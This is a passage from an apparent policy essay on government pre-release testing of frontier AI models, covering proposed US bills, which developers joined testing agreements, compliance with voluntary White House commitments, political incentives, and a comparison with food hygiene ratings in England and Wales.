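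The bill's fines are much larger than those in Illinois. A company that skipped the yearly audit could be fined up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict development work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Congress has since received a revised FRONTIER Act and two rival proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The revised act sets no binding federal safety standards and wouldn't override stronger state laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original would have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

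Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer that refused review could not release its model, just as a drug company cannot sell a new drug without FDA approval, so private tests would no longer be an alternative. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and developers would not choose those evaluators. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

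None of the three is law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has opposed rules that could hold back the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### Who joined and who stayed out

OpenAI and Anthropic began giving the US government early access to their models in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in spring 2026. Meta was not among the five, and it had also refused to sign the European code in 2025. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

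Yet Meta did sign the White House accord, which has no schedule, penalties or government tests. One company's choices are weak evidence, but they fit the prediction that less demanding commitments attract developers who don't sign stricter ones.

No Chinese developer was among the five either. The US center could still test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, because anyone can download them. A developer that makes its model downloadable can't prevent outside tests, although those tests may happen only after release.

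Some of the US center's more than 40 evaluations covered models that developers never released to the public. Nobody seems to have published how many leading models came out without a government test, so it isn't possible to calculate a participation rate for models.

Counting participants also overstates how much testing happens. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. That is about half the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. A developer can therefore reduce the burden of taking part by allowing the tester less time.

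### How well companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, made voluntary commitments to the White House that included outside testing before release. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on their public record of keeping these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average of 17%. The scores may be too low for companies that did work they didn't publicise, and unpublicised work is especially likely in security.

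Companies were also slow to give governments access. Politico reported in April 2024, about six months after the UK's AI safety summit, that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory that had given the UK institute anything close to pre-release access. Others did so later.

This record only partly fits the model of a pact between rivals. The model predicts that promises will fail when nobody can see who breaks them, and many of these commitments were hard to check. But it also predicts that one visible breach can make everyone stop complying, whereas companies kept some promises, neglected others, and went on to sign new ones. They may have been responding to governments and the public more than to each other.

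### When politics matters more than price

Only two of the five developers had government testing agreements before spring 2026. The political situation had changed by the time the other three joined. Anthropic's Mythos model had proved able to find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system, and the White House was considering a formal review process. Government tests had been free from the start, so a change in price can't explain why the three joined.

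The score model would have predicted that no developer would join government testing. Government testers often keep their findings private, so a developer gains no sales from a good result, and having to spend even a little staff time should be enough to deter it. The model leaves out the developer's relationship with the government, which seems to have been the main reason to take part.

The government showed in June how much that relationship could matter. It imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Anthropic at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

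The developer in the earlier examples, which has $10 billion in revenue, would lose about $41 million if it lost its newest model for 30 days. If refusing a government test raised the chance of that loss by just over 12 percentage points, the developer would gain by accepting a test that cost it $5 million.

However, cooperating may not protect a developer. Anthropic had been submitting models since 2024 and still faced the export controls. The Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. If the government is about as likely to punish developers that cooperate as those that don't, the threat of punishment gives developers no reason to take a test.

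Political pressure can also change quickly. Administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do outside reviews, and David Sacks had dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience". The president then endorsed independent audits a few weeks before the midterm elections, when more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI rules, as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. A scheme that relies on such pressure could lose its members when voters turn to other issues.

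### Hygiene ratings in England and Wales

No AI scheme has both a voluntary and a mandatory version to compare, but British food hygiene ratings offer a close equivalent. Local councils inspect restaurants, takeaways and food shops and rate them from 0 to 5. Businesses in Wales have had to display their rating since November 2013, while display is voluntary in England.

Audits for the Food Standards Agency in the late 2010s found the rating on display at about half of the businesses checked in England and at more than 80% in Wales. In England, businesses with low ratings were much less likely to display them. The cut-off model predicts this pattern, which occurred even though putting up the sticker cost almost nothing and anyone could look up the rating online. Customers evidently didn't judge businesses without a sticker as harshly as the unravelling argument assumes.

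A business in Wales that doesn't display its rating typically faces a fixed penalty of £200. Such a small fine can work because anyone walking past can see that the sticker is missing. A missing audit report would be almost as easy to spot, so the fines in Illinois could also produce high compliance.

The comparison covers only whether businesses display their results, since councils inspect them in both countries. An AI developer in a voluntary scheme can avoid the test, so a mandate could make a bigger difference for AI than it did for hygiene ratings. Council inspectors also assign the ratings, and restaurants don't choose their inspectors. The Illinois law requires developers to publish an audit but lets them pick the auditor, so it could achieve the same high rate of disclosure with much less reliable results.
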